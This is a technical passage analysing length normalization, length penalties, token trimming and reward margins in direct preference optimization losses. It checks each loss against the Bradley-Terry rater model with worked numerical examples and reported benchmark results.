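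The same reading identifies SimPO's target. KL from a uniform reference equals a constant times the average length, minus the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π(y|x) and measures how unpredictable its responses are. So SimPO without a margin maximizes

(average of |y|·r(x, y) + β · entropy) / (average of |y|).

In this expression, only the raters' reward favors fluent language. Suppose fluent text has an entropy of 1 per token and random strings have 11.5. At β = 2.5, which is within the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, the entropy term adds about 26 more for random strings than for fluent text. Fluent text would score higher only if its reward were at least 26 higher, which under Bradley-Terry means that raters would choose the random string less than once in 200 billion comparisons.

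SimPO models do not write random strings, because training never comes near this target. The pairs compare fluent responses, and training starts from a fluent model. Meng and colleagues attribute the low KL divergence they observe to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. These are features of the training run, so we cannot predict from the loss alone what policy a developer will get.

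Meng and colleagues instead justify the average log-probability as the quantity that approximately guides generation. They report that after DPO training, the winner had a higher average log-probability than the loser in only about half the training pairs. Their argument fits beam search, which builds several candidate responses and often ranks them by average log-probability. But when a model samples one token at a time, the probability of a response is π(y|x), the product of its token probabilities. Ranking responses by this probability can give a different order from ranking them by average log-probability. For example, a 20-token response averaging −0.9 per token has a higher average than a 10-token response averaging −1, but their totals are −18 and −10, so the shorter response is about 3,000 times more likely to be sampled.

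DPO's derivation doesn't require the preferred response to have the higher average log-probability per token, since even its best policy can make a good response less likely than a poor one.

### A judge whose reward grows with length

In *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, Malladi justifies dividing by length based on how the pairs were labeled. She assumes that a language model judged them with reward r_LM(x, y) = |y|·r*(x, y), where r* is the reward with the effect of length removed. She wants the policy's average log-probability to equal r*, so she puts the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities inside σ.

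But Malladi's two equations support the loss without length normalization. If r_LM = |y|·r* and r* = log π(y|x)/|y|, then r_LM = log π(y|x). A judge who follows Bradley-Terry with reward r_LM picks a over b with probability σ(log π(a|x) − log π(b|x)), which contains no division by length. Malladi acknowledges that she worked backwards from length normalization, and that there is no reason to think r* follows Bradley-Terry.

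In a small example, dividing by length does not remove this judge's bias toward longer responses. If r* is 0.01 for both a 100-token and a 200-token response, the judge's rewards are 1 and 2, and it picks the longer one 73% of the time. The normalized loss fits a gap of 1 in favor of the longer response, even though r* is equal. With a uniform reference and β = 100, the trained policy writes the longer response 77% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary DPO with β = 1.

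If a developer instead wanted to maximize r* minus the usual KL penalty, the loss would have to multiply each log-ratio by length. The judge's log-odds would be

β·|a|·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β·|b|·log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)) + (|a| − |b|)·β log Z(x),

and log Z would no longer cancel. This is much less convenient than DPO, and it changes the loss in the opposite direction from SimPO.

DPO's derivation divides by Z(x), a sum over every possible response, and Malladi also warns that this sum may not be finite if length has no limit. It is always finite when rewards have an upper bound, but her assumption makes the judge's reward grow with length. Suppose the reference policy ends its response with probability 1% after each token, and r* is the same positive number for every response. DPO's sum is then finite only if r* is below about 0.01β. Fitting the normalized loss to the same labels makes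 the exponent grow with |y|², so the sum is infinite for every positive r*. A maximum length would keep both sums finite.

Her link between length normalization and average reward is sounder. It describes the target well if raters choose by quality per token, which is a different assumption from reward growing in proportion to length.

### One probability in place of many

Zhou and colleagues bring length normalization into their framework with a lemma about averages. It shows that the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, π(y|x)^(1/|y|), is the single number with the smallest sum of KL-type divergences to them. For token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.045 and the geometric mean is 0.36. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average log-probability of the tokens, so substituting the geometric mean for π(y|x) in the reward formula gives SimPO's score.

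The geometric mean is one of several choices. Reversing the two arguments of the divergence gives the ordinary mean, 0.5. Zhou and colleagues show that a different divergence gives a length term instead.

The substitution also breaks the connection with the policy's objective. The reward formula comes from maximizing over probabilities that sum to one, but the geometric means do not sum to one. In the three-response example, the trained probabilities of 39%, 46% and 14% have geometric means of 0.91, 0.96 and 0.82, which sum to 2.70. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that a length-normalized probability is no longer a strict probability measure. A model cannot sample from these numbers, so we learn nothing about the responses it writes by showing that the numbers would maximize an average reward. The lemma is consistent with Bradley-Terry choices, because each response still has one score, but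 it does not establish a target for the policy.

Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, take a related approach by adding an averaging operator to the step that turns a reward into its best policy. This makes the averaging explicit, but the operator does not follow from the original reinforcement-learning problem.

### Maximum entropy

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive part of SimPO by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. If the policy maximizes the average reward plus α times its entropy, the best policy is exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x). Solving for the reward and putting it into Bradley-Terry gives

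P(a beats b) = σ(α log π(a|x) − α log π(b|x)).

This derivation of a loss without a reference policy is valid, but it uses total log-probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün state that length normalization and the margin do not follow from it. They add the normalization afterwards by scaling α with response length.

That scaling would prevent the cancellation the derivation relies on. With a coefficient of α/|y|, the reward becomes (α/|y|)(log π(y|x) + log Z(x)), and comparing two responses leaves the term α(1/|a| − 1/|b|) log Z(x). Dropping this term wouldn't solve the problem, because the resulting policy would be different. In the three-response example, multiplying the reward by length and then rescaling gives 24%, 67% and 9%. Adding a constant to every reward would also change these figures, although it wouldn't change any rater's choices. The ratio objective avoids both problems because its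 constant c is also multiplied by length.

Çağatan and Akgün then tested entropy bonuses in online reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three over-optimized the reward model, whatever the size of the bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion model failed to beat its starting point even at half that rate. Training with a KL penalty was stable at 10⁻⁶.

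The results fit the calculation above, in which an entropy bonus does nothing to keep a model close to ordinary language. They are weaker evidence about SimPO itself, because the online experiments used the reward r − (β/|y|) log π(y|x), which averages the penalty over tokens and so has the stray β/|y| term. Each configuration also had only one run. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO is safer because its fixed dataset and margin limit how far the policy can move.

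### Token weights and a "near-optimal" policy

Huang and colleagues start from a more general objective, in which some tokens count more than others. Each token t in a response has a weight a_t, and the weights sum to one. The policy maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β·|y|·Σ a_t·log(π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before t. With equal weights of 1/|y|, this is the ordinary objective behind DPO. Removing the factor |y| while keeping equal weights gives the averaged penalty.

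The derivation treats the weighted sum as the log-probability of a response and then follows DPO's steps. Huang and colleagues call the result "near-optimal" because the average is still over responses from the real policy π, while the weighted probabilities belong to a different distribution. Rescaling the weighted probabilities to sum to one does not remove this mismatch. Huang and colleagues say that finding the true optimum would require complex dynamic programming over tokens.

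They do prove a bound on the error, measured as the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. The bound shrinks to zero as the weights become equal, but their weights, which come from the model's own attention, are far from equal. In one of their datasets, the largest weight in a preferred response averages 0.0915 and responses average 357 tokens, so the top token counts about 33 times as much as the average one. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With responses of about 360 tokens, that would require that no token's log-ratio exceed about 0.00002. Ordinary training changes token probabilities by far more than that, so the theorem does not show that the policy is close to optimal.

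The bound also doesn't cover the length-normalized variant, because the bound requires the scaled weights to average one. Huang and colleagues describe that variant as maximizing average reward per token even when that lowers total reward, and suggest this as a reason it scored lower on two of their benchmarks. Their description is nearly right for equal weights, but the loss leads to average reward divided by average length, which can differ from the average of each response's reward per token. If a policy alternates between 10-token responses with a total reward of 10 and 40-token responses with a total reward of 0, the average of its per-token rewards is 0.5, but its average reward divided by its average length is 5/25, or 0.2.

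Attention weights also raise a problem for the choice model that plain length normalization does not, because a response's weights can depend on which response it is compared with. Huang and colleagues show the reference model both responses, ask which is better, and measure how much attention it gives each token when it answers. They hide the labels and try both orders, so the weights do not depend on which response won, but they can still change from one pairing to another. Suppose a two-token response has token log-ratios of 4 and 0, and β = 1. If its weights are 0.5 and 0.5 against one response, its score is 4; if they are 0.75 and 0.25 against another, its score is 6. If the other two responses keep the same scores in every comparison, the log-odds around the cycle of three comparisons add up to 2 or −2, depending on the direction. A single reward per response would make them add up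 to zero, so no such reward can produce these choices. With length normalization, one always exists.

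## Do length penalties and token trimming keep the choice model?

Instead of dividing by length, a developer can charge for it. Park and colleagues have the policy maximize

average of [r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward behind the raters' choices and α is the price of one token. Later papers call this method R-DPO. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model of the rater and deliberately changes the target. Two other methods, SamPO and LD-DPO, trim or discount the extra tokens of the longer response. A response's score then depends on its opponent, and in general no single reward can produce the choices these losses describe.

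### Charging for each token

The derivation follows DPO's, with r − α|y| in place of r. Solving for the raters' reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x).

Raters choose by r, so the whole expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The last term cancels, and the loss on a pair is

−log σ(Δ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

Suppose 73% of raters prefer a 200-token answer to a 100-token one, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1. If α is 0.01, the length term supplies all of that, so training settles at Δ = 0 and leaves the odds between the two answers as they were under the reference policy. If 73% prefer the shorter answer instead, its implicit reward must exceed the longer answer's by 2. For any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C still add up to the log-odds of A over C, and the lengths are known before the rater chooses, so the loss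 passes the link, score and timing tests.

The ideal policy is very sensitive to α, because each extra token multiplies the odds of an equally liked answer by exp(−α/β). With β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, that factor is about 0.90, and 100 extra tokens divide the odds by about 22,000. Park and colleagues used α = 0.01 for dialogues, yet the models they trained with this penalty still wrote slightly longer answers than the model before preference training. Raters' preference for length could offset the penalty only if 73% of raters preferred an answer for being 100 tokens longer. Training more likely stopped far short of the ideal policy.

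Those experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge. Penalized models trained at a low β matched the average length of ordinary DPO models trained at β = 0.5, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. They also moved further from the reference policy, so the penalty does more than strengthen the KL term. At a fixed β, the penalty's effect on win rates was not statistically significant. The implicit reward still rose with length on the policy's own answers at every α tested.

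### Biased raters or a wish for brevity

The same loss has two interpretations. In one, raters like long answers for good reasons, but the developer wants shorter ones, perhaps because tokens cost money. The policy then maximizes something other than the raters' preferences, and α measures how strongly the developer prefers shorter answers.

In the other account, raters overvalue length. They choose by r*(x, y) + α|y|, where r* is the quality they would endorse on reflection, and the policy should maximize r*. Substituting r = r* + α|y| into the objective above converts the first account into this one. The predicted choices and the trained policy are the same, but choosing α now means claiming that raters overvalue length by that amount, which could be false.

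We cannot test that claim from choices alone. If 73% prefer the 200-token answer to the 100-token one, the quality gap could be 1 with α = 0, 0 with α = 0.01, or −1 with α = 0.02. Every value of α fits equally well because the implicit reward can shift to offset it.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a general version of this result. Their method gives each rater k a bias θ_k toward responses with some declared attribute, and fits these biases along with the policy. If enough raters judge the same pairs, the votes determine how biased the raters are relative to one another, but not the bias they share. Moving an amount c of shared bias into the reward changes no choice probability, but it multiplies the trained policy's odds for a response with the attribute by exp(c/β). If β and c are both 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7. Ferrara and colleagues therefore call the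 choice of shared level a normative decision.

Chatbot leaderboards do estimate a length effect from votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, adds differences in length and formatting to a Bradley-Terry model. The model can estimate the length effect because each chatbot has a single rating across all its battles, while its answers vary in length. DPO lacks that constraint because it allows every response its own reward. The paper warns against reading even the arena's adjusted ratings as pure skill.

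Developers usually set α by some other criterion. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a DPO-trained model to label new pairs of responses. Winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers, and setting α = 0.023 made winners 21 characters shorter on average. Equal average lengths are the right goal only if quality is unrelated to length in those responses. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tried several settings and found α = 0.01 best, but at that setting R-DPO shortened answers by only 6% over repeated rounds of DPO.

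### Which offsets leave the link alone

The same reasoning applies to any offset of the form h(a) − h(b), where h assigns one number to each response. As the target test showed, the link stays logistic, and the policy maximizes r − h instead of r.

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), choices fit Bradley-Terry if and only if the odds of choosing a over b equal a number for a divided by a number for b. The offset multiplies these odds by exp(h(a))/exp(h(b)), so the new odds still have this form.

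The function h can be nonlinear and still satisfy the rule, as long as it depends on each response's own length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a reward model's length bias and removes it, and *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects scores after training, using only a batch of scored responses. But if longer responses are better on average, such a correction can also remove some of the reward for their quality. *One Bias After Another* attributes some newer reward models' preference for concise wrong answers to training data curated against verbosity.

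A theorem in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* shows that offsets of known size do not reveal how noisy the raters are on a given prompt if the offsets all have the form h(a) − h(b). This holds even when the exact comparison scores are known. A length penalty with a known α has this form, so it cannot separate noisy raters from small differences in quality.

BA-DPO itself breaks the rule when applied to length. Its theorem assumes an attribute that belongs to each response, but the length experiment calls a response "long" if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. Among responses of 100, 140 and 200 words, only the comparison of 200 with 100 gets the bias term, so the offsets around the triangle sum to θ or −θ instead of zero. The model still coherently describes raters who notice only large differences in length. No reward can fully absorb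 the term, so suitable triples could in principle reveal θ, which the theorem rules out for an attribute such as a signature.

### A length term from a different average

Zhou and colleagues derive both division by length and R-DPO's length term from the same lemma about averages. For R-DPO, they replace KL with the Itakura-Saito divergence, another Bregman divergence, which changes the geometric mean of the token probabilities to the harmonic mean. They write the logarithm of the harmonic mean as log π(y|x) + α_y|y|.

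Here α_y differs between responses and changes during training. For token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.045 and the harmonic mean is 0.23, so α_y is 0.54. For three tokens that each have probability 0.5, it is 0.46. Any two positive numbers can be related this way if α_y is free to vary, so the formula doesn't show that there is a fixed adjustment per token. The harmonic mean always lies between the smallest and largest token probabilities, so it is more like an average than a penalty that grows with length. If α_y were the same constant for the policy and the reference, it would cancel from their log-ratio.

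Zhou and colleagues note that the bounds on α_y depend on length, and suggest multiplying by |y| − 1 instead of |y|. This accounts for length better, but α_y still depends on the token probabilities. The harmonic mean gives each response one score, so using it preserves Bradley-Terry choices but not R-DPO's target.

### Sampling tokens from the longer response

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, introduced SamPO. For each pair, it randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and adds up the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. If u_a and u_b are the average log-ratios per token, the expected gap is

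β · min(|a|, |b|) · (u_a − u_b).

This equals the length-normalized gap multiplied by the shorter length. That multiplier depends on the pair, so the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C need not equal the gap between A and C. The next example uses three responses with β = 0.5.

| Comparison | Average log-ratios per token | Shorter length | SamPO's expected log-odds | Implied choice rate |
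|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens over 20 | 0.2 and 0 | 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 tokens over 40 | 0 and −0.2 | 20 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 tokens over 40 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 10 | 2 | 88% |

The sum around the triangle is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Under Bradley-Terry it would be zero, so the last comparison would have log-odds of 3, a choice rate of 95%. The ranking is still consistent, as it always is under the expected score, because the response with the higher average log-ratio wins each comparison. The sum is zero only if the two shortest responses have equal lengths or the two longest have equal average log-ratios.

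SamPO can therefore misfit raters whom DPO would fit exactly. Suppose Bradley-Terry raters have a reward gap of 1 between the 10-token and 20-token responses, and another gap of 1 between the 20-token and 40-token ones. If SamPO matches both gaps, its expected gap between the 10-token and 40-token responses is 1.5, but the true gap is 2. With only one pair per prompt, this conflict doesn't appear, but the log-ratio that training assigns to a response still depends on the length of the response it is compared with. Sampling noise, which the expected score leaves out, also raises the average loss when log-ratios vary from token to token.

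Lu and colleagues tested SamPO and DPO on two subsets of a preference dataset, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. DPO averaged 51.0 across five benchmarks when trained on the longer-preferred subset, but only 40.6 when trained on the shorter-preferred one. SamPO reached 49.7 on the shorter-preferred subset. This is good evidence that trimming makes training less sensitive to length. But keeping only pairs in which the shorter response won makes brevity appear to determine the choice, so part of DPO's drop comes from fitting the selected labels accurately.

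### Discounting the tokens at the end

LD-DPO, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, leaves the log-probabilities of tokens up to the shorter response's length unchanged and multiplies those of later tokens by a number κ between 0 and 1. The loss is the same as DPO's when κ = 1 and ignores the later tokens when κ = 0.

If the reference policy gets the same discount and each response's log-ratio is spread evenly over its tokens, the sum around the triangle is (1 − κ) times SamPO's, or 0.5 for the responses in the table at κ = 0.5. If only the trained policy gets the discount, the gap does not start at zero. With 100 extra tokens at an average log-probability of −1, κ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the longer response starts with a lead of 5, the same lead R-DPO's length term gives it at α = 0.05.

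Uneven log-ratios can also produce a cycle, which cannot happen with SamPO's expected score. Suppose β = 1, κ = 0.5 and both policies are discounted. A 10-token response has a total log-ratio of 2. A 20-token response has −2 over its first ten tokens and 7 over the rest, and a 40-token response has 3 over its first ten and 0 over the rest. The 10-token response then beats the 20-token response by 0.5, the 20-token response beats the 40-token response by 2, and the 40-token response beats the 10-token response by 1.

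The paper's case for the discount starts from the derivatives of DPO's loss, which is more sensitive to the winner's probability than to the loser's when the winner is less probable, as longer responses usually are. This difference comes from taking derivatives with respect to probabilities. The loss uses log-probabilities, and its derivatives with respect to those are equal in size, βσ(−Δ), whatever the responses' lengths. Length still affects training, because a longer response contributes more token terms to each parameter update.

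### What the methods do to length and quality

The LD-DPO paper compared the methods in six settings. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average answer lengths for two of those settings.

| Method | Llama3-8B base: win rate | Tokens | Llama3-8B-Instruct: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 167 | 38.3% | 326 |
| DPO | 12.6% | 235 | 40.2% | 393 |
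| R-DPO | 12.2% | 155 | 41.1% | 318 |
| SamPO | 14.6% | 200 | 40.8% | 368 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8% | 144 | 44.0% | 308 |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate in all six settings. However, the researchers tried ten values of κ for LD-DPO and only one value of α, 0.05, for R-DPO, which favors LD-DPO. The best κ ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the instruction-tuned models. Performance fell as κ approached zero, so the later tokens evidently contain preferences worth learning.

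SamPO's results vary more between studies. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, Lu and colleagues report a win rate of 32.0% with SamPO and 23.2% with DPO, with answers of 375 and 422 tokens respectively. The LD-DPO paper found an advantage of only 0.6 points for the same model. In Lu and colleagues' smaller experiments, SamPO cut dialogue answers from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened summaries from 54 to 70. In their human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model on reading, reasoning and role-play, 78% of SamPO's answers were acceptable, compared with 72% of DPO's.

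Ferrara and colleagues ran several methods on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human raters. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, answers averaged 289 tokens before preference training, 385 after DPO, 421 after SamPO and 311 after R-DPO with α = 0.005. BA-DPO increased length by about half as much as DPO did. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SamPO and DPO produced answers of about the same length.

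They argue that R-DPO overcorrected for length, because its implicit reward predicted raters' choices 4 percentage points less accurately when the two responses differed substantially in length than when they did not. This result is consistent with overcorrection but doesn't establish it, because a perfectly corrected reward could show the same pattern. Suppose every quality gap is 1, raters add a bias of 1 toward the longer response, and the longer response is better half the time. True quality then predicts 73% of choices between responses of similar length but only 69% of the others, because the bias cancels the quality gap whenever the shorter response is better.

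Stronger length penalties can shorten answers while increasing another bias. With R-DPO at α = 0.02, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO. Ferrara and colleagues connect this with the pattern in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), in which correcting one bias redirects training pressure toward another.

### Putting the length in the prompt

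LIFT-DPO, which the LD-DPO paper discusses as an earlier approach, changes the training prompts and keeps DPO's loss. If the prompt includes a length limit, the reward r(x, y) can depend on whether the response respects it. A 200-token answer may then have a high reward under one prompt and a low reward under another, but each response still has a single score for a given prompt. The policy maximizes the reward for the request it was given, so the developer doesn't need to choose an α. The labels have to reflect the limit, because if raters ignore it and pick the longer answer, the policy learns to ignore it too.

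## What does a reward margin assume about the rater?

A length penalty shifts a comparison by an amount that depends on the two responses, whereas a margin γ shifts it against whichever response won. With the margin, the loss on a pair is −log σ(Δ − γ), where Δ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. This loss is exactly right for raters who may also declare a tie, provided that the data include the ties. Most preference data contain only winners and losers, and on such data a margin makes the learned reward gaps too large.

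### From Llama 2 to SimPO

Researchers used margins to train separate reward models before adding them to direct alignment losses. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters had to choose one of two responses and then grade how much better it was. In the reward model's loss, Meta's researchers subtracted a margin from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, with larger margins for stronger grades. They tried two sets of margins and measured how often the reward model scored the chosen response higher on held-out pairs.

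| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | – | – | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains in accuracy are small and come mostly from the clearest pairs. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can't show whether the gaps between scores are the right size. A histogram of the scores shows that margins split them toward two extremes, and that larger margins widen the split. The paper warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change.

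*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew. Raters still graded their choices, but Meta now used the grades to filter the data, keeping only pairs in which the winner was "better" or "significantly better" for both reward-model and DPO training. Margins remain common elsewhere, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents a fixed margin as a standard extension of the reward-model loss.

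SimPO uses the same margin, γ, for every pair, and Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.5. SimPO scores a response as β times its average log-probability per token, so a winner meets the margin when its average exceeds the loser's by at least γ/β. With β between 2.0 and 2.5, the geometric mean of the winner's token probabilities must exceed the loser's by a minimum factor of 1.2 to 2.1, depending on γ and β.

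SimPO borrows the justification for its margin, γ, from classification, where a wider margin between classes often helps a model generalize. As γ increased, the trained model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but winning responses became less probable, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Setting γ to zero reduced the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral base model, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for an instruction-tuned one. A moderate margin can therefore help training, but we can't infer from these results what kind of rater it describes.

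### A threshold for declaring a tie

In the example used for the timing test, response a led b by 1 in reward, and the designer subtracted a margin of 0.5 from the winner's lead. This gave a 62% chance that a wins and an 18% chance that b wins. The remaining 20% is the tie rate if raters can declare a tie.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built a version of DPO on this idea, using a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. A rater perceives the true gap Δ between a and b plus logistic noise. If the perceived difference is above γ, the rater picks a. If it is below −γ, the rater picks b, and anything in between is a tie. The probabilities are

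P(a wins) = σ(Δ − γ),

P(b wins) = σ(−Δ − γ),

P(tie) = (e^(2γ) − 1) · σ(Δ − γ) · σ(−Δ − γ).

The probabilities of a clear win for either response and of a tie sum to one. The margin loss −log σ(Δ − γ) is therefore the correct loss for a clear win, while a tie has its own loss, −log P(tie), which is lowest when the reward gap Δ is zero. With unlimited data, training on both wins and ties recovers the true gap. The data also determine γ, because two equally good responses tie with probability tanh(γ/2). This is 24% for γ = 0.5, 46% for γ = 1 and 64% for γ = 1.5. Comparing these figures with how often raters call similar responses equal would help test whether SimPO's margins describe raters.

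Chen and colleagues also built a version of DPO on Davidson's 1970 model, which makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. They set this model and Rao and Kupper's so that responses with equal rewards tie half the time, which requires γ = log 3 ≈ 1.1 in Rao and Kupper's. Davidson's probability of a clear win then simplifies to σ(Δ/2)². A rater would match this model if they judged the pair twice, independently and with half the usual reward gap each time, and declared a tie whenever the two verdicts differed.

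If a developer discards the ties, the effect on DPO depends on the model. In Davidson's model, the odds of a win for a against a win for b are always e^Δ, as in Bradley-Terry, so ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs recovers the right gap, although it wastes data. In Rao and Kupper's model, the odds among clear wins are more lopsided than e^Δ, so DPO overstates the gap.

Chen and colleagues trained models to translate and to summarize, with and without response pairs of nearly equal quality. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response marked as the winner, hurt performance. Labeling them as ties and using either tie model avoided this drop and kept the policy closer to its reference. The experiments are a better test of the losses than of the rater models, because no rater declared these ties. For translation, the researchers chose the two candidates out of 32 with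 the closest scores on an automatic quality metric, and for summaries they chose the pair with the smallest reward gap under a DPO-trained model.

### When the data contain no ties

Suppose Rao-Kupper raters have a threshold of 1, and the reward for response a is 0.58 higher than for b. Then 40% of them pick a, 17% pick b and 43% declare a tie. If the developer discards the ties, a wins 70% of the remaining comparisons. The table shows other raters and reward gaps that could produce the same 70%. Its last column gives the factor by which the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a over b at β = 0.5.

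| Account of the 70% | Reward gap | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper raters, ties discarded | 0.58 | × 3.2 |
| Bradley-Terry raters, who never tie | 0.85 | × 5.4 |
| Rao-Kupper raters who toss a coin instead of declaring a tie | 1.05 | × 8.2 |
| Margin loss with γ = 1 | 1.43 | × 17 |

The last row comes from the link test. The average loss is −0.7 log σ(Δ − 1) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ − 1), which is lowest at Δ ≈ 1.43. In general, if a share p of the records favor a, the margin loss settles where

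p/(1 − p) = (1 + e^(Δ−γ)) / (1 + e^(−Δ−γ)).

For Rao-Kupper raters whose ties are missing, the correct formula is the same with the sign of γ reversed:

p/(1 − p) = (1 + e^(Δ+γ)) / (1 + e^(−Δ+γ)).

When a developer has discarded ties, ordinary DPO already overstates the gap, and the margin adds to the error. When a developer forces raters to choose, as Meta did, the situation is closer to the coin-toss row, where DPO understates the gap. An upward correction is justified there, but the margin loss corrects by much more than is needed.

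With γ = 1, the margin loss multiplies very small Bradley-Terry gaps by 1.86 and adds about 1 to large ones, so gaps that added up before no longer do. In the example of the three replies, raters choose polite over blunt 73% of the time, blunt over rude 73%, and polite over rude 88%. Fitted separately with the margin loss, these comparisons would have gaps of 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88. But each reply has only one score, so the third gap must equal the sum of the other two. Trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons, the policy would end up with gaps of 1.54, 1.54 and 3.08. It would then give the polite reply a probability of 0.91, compared with 0.76 under DPO with the same β of 0.5.

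DPO with β ≈ 0.32 would produce exactly the same policy. In this example, the margin therefore has the same effect on the policy as a weaker KL penalty, but it also introduces a misfit that DPO doesn't have. The misfit disappears if each prompt has only one pair of responses, but the gaps are still too large.

A rater could in principle have the margin loss's implied link as a true choice curve, because its probabilities sum to one. But for γ above log 2 ≈ 0.69, no random-utility model in which the two responses have independent noise from the same distribution can produce that curve. In such a model, choice rates rise fastest where the responses are equally good. This is because the slope of the curve at a reward gap of Δ measures how much the noise distribution overlaps with a copy of itself shifted by Δ, and the overlap is greatest with no shift. With γ = 1, the implied choice rate rises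 faster at a gap of 1.3 (14.5 percentage points per unit of reward) than at a gap of zero (13.4). Most of the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for γ lies above log 2.

Real training rarely reaches these minima, since most pairs have a single label. A margin mainly changes how long a pair keeps affecting the model. DPO scales each update by σ(−Δ), which is 0.12 once the winner leads by 2. With a margin of 1, the factor is σ(1 − 2) ≈ 0.27. The model therefore learns more from pairs it already ranks correctly, which may explain the better ranking accuracy and the damage at high γ.

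### A home advantage belongs to a side, not to the winner

Meng and colleagues mention in a footnote that this margin is known as a home advantage in Bradley-Terry models, and Zhou and colleagues repeat the comparison. The margin differs from a home advantage because everyone knows which team is at home before the match starts.

Suppose two football teams are equally strong and the home side wins 73% of the time. The log-odds of a home win are the home side's strength minus the visitors', plus a constant h, which is 1 here. If Δ is the winner's strength minus the loser's, the loss is −log σ(Δ + h) when the home side won and −log σ(Δ − h) when the visitors won. The margin loss uses −log σ(Δ − γ) for every match, as if every winner had been the visiting team.

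As a result, preference pairs cannot determine γ the way match results can determine h. Fitting h to the match results gives 1, because a larger value makes the visitors' wins too improbable. But if γ is learned from preference pairs, the loss keeps falling as γ becomes more negative, because every recorded preference becomes more probable. Recorded ties would prevent this, because under Rao and Kupper's model ties become impossible as γ falls to zero. Without them, developers have to choose γ by an outside criterion, such as a benchmark score.

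In preference data, the response shown on the left naturally corresponds to the home team, and the constant for screen position in the timing test corresponds to h.

### Offsets based on scores

A constant margin treats a typo and a dangerous error alike. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, let the margin depend on how much better the winner is. Their method, ODPO, uses the loss −log σ(Δ − δ), with

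δ = α · f(score of winner − score of loser),

where f is an increasing function and the scores come from people or from an automatic classifier.

The margin loss is derived from Gumbel noise in the rater's impressions, as in the random-utility account of Bradley-Terry. The probability that the rater's impression of the winner exceeds their impression of the loser by more than the margin δ is then σ(Δ − δ). This calculation is correct, but a preference label records only that the rater's impression of the winner was higher, not that the gap exceeded δ. It is therefore wrong to call the product of these probabilities the likelihood of the preference data.

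In one case, ODPO has a sound interpretation anyway. If f is the identity, δ is α times a difference between one number for the winner and one for the loser. It is then a separable offset like the length penalty, and the link stays logistic. With s(x, y) for the score, the fit gives

Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + α[s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)],

so the policy maximizes r + αs minus the KL penalty. If s measures safety, for instance, ODPO gives safety extra weight beyond what raters gave it. If s is the raters' own reward, the target is (1 + α)r, and the ideal policy is the one DPO would produce with β/(1 + α). For the three replies with β = 0.5 and α = 1, the polite reply would end at 0.96 instead of 0.76.

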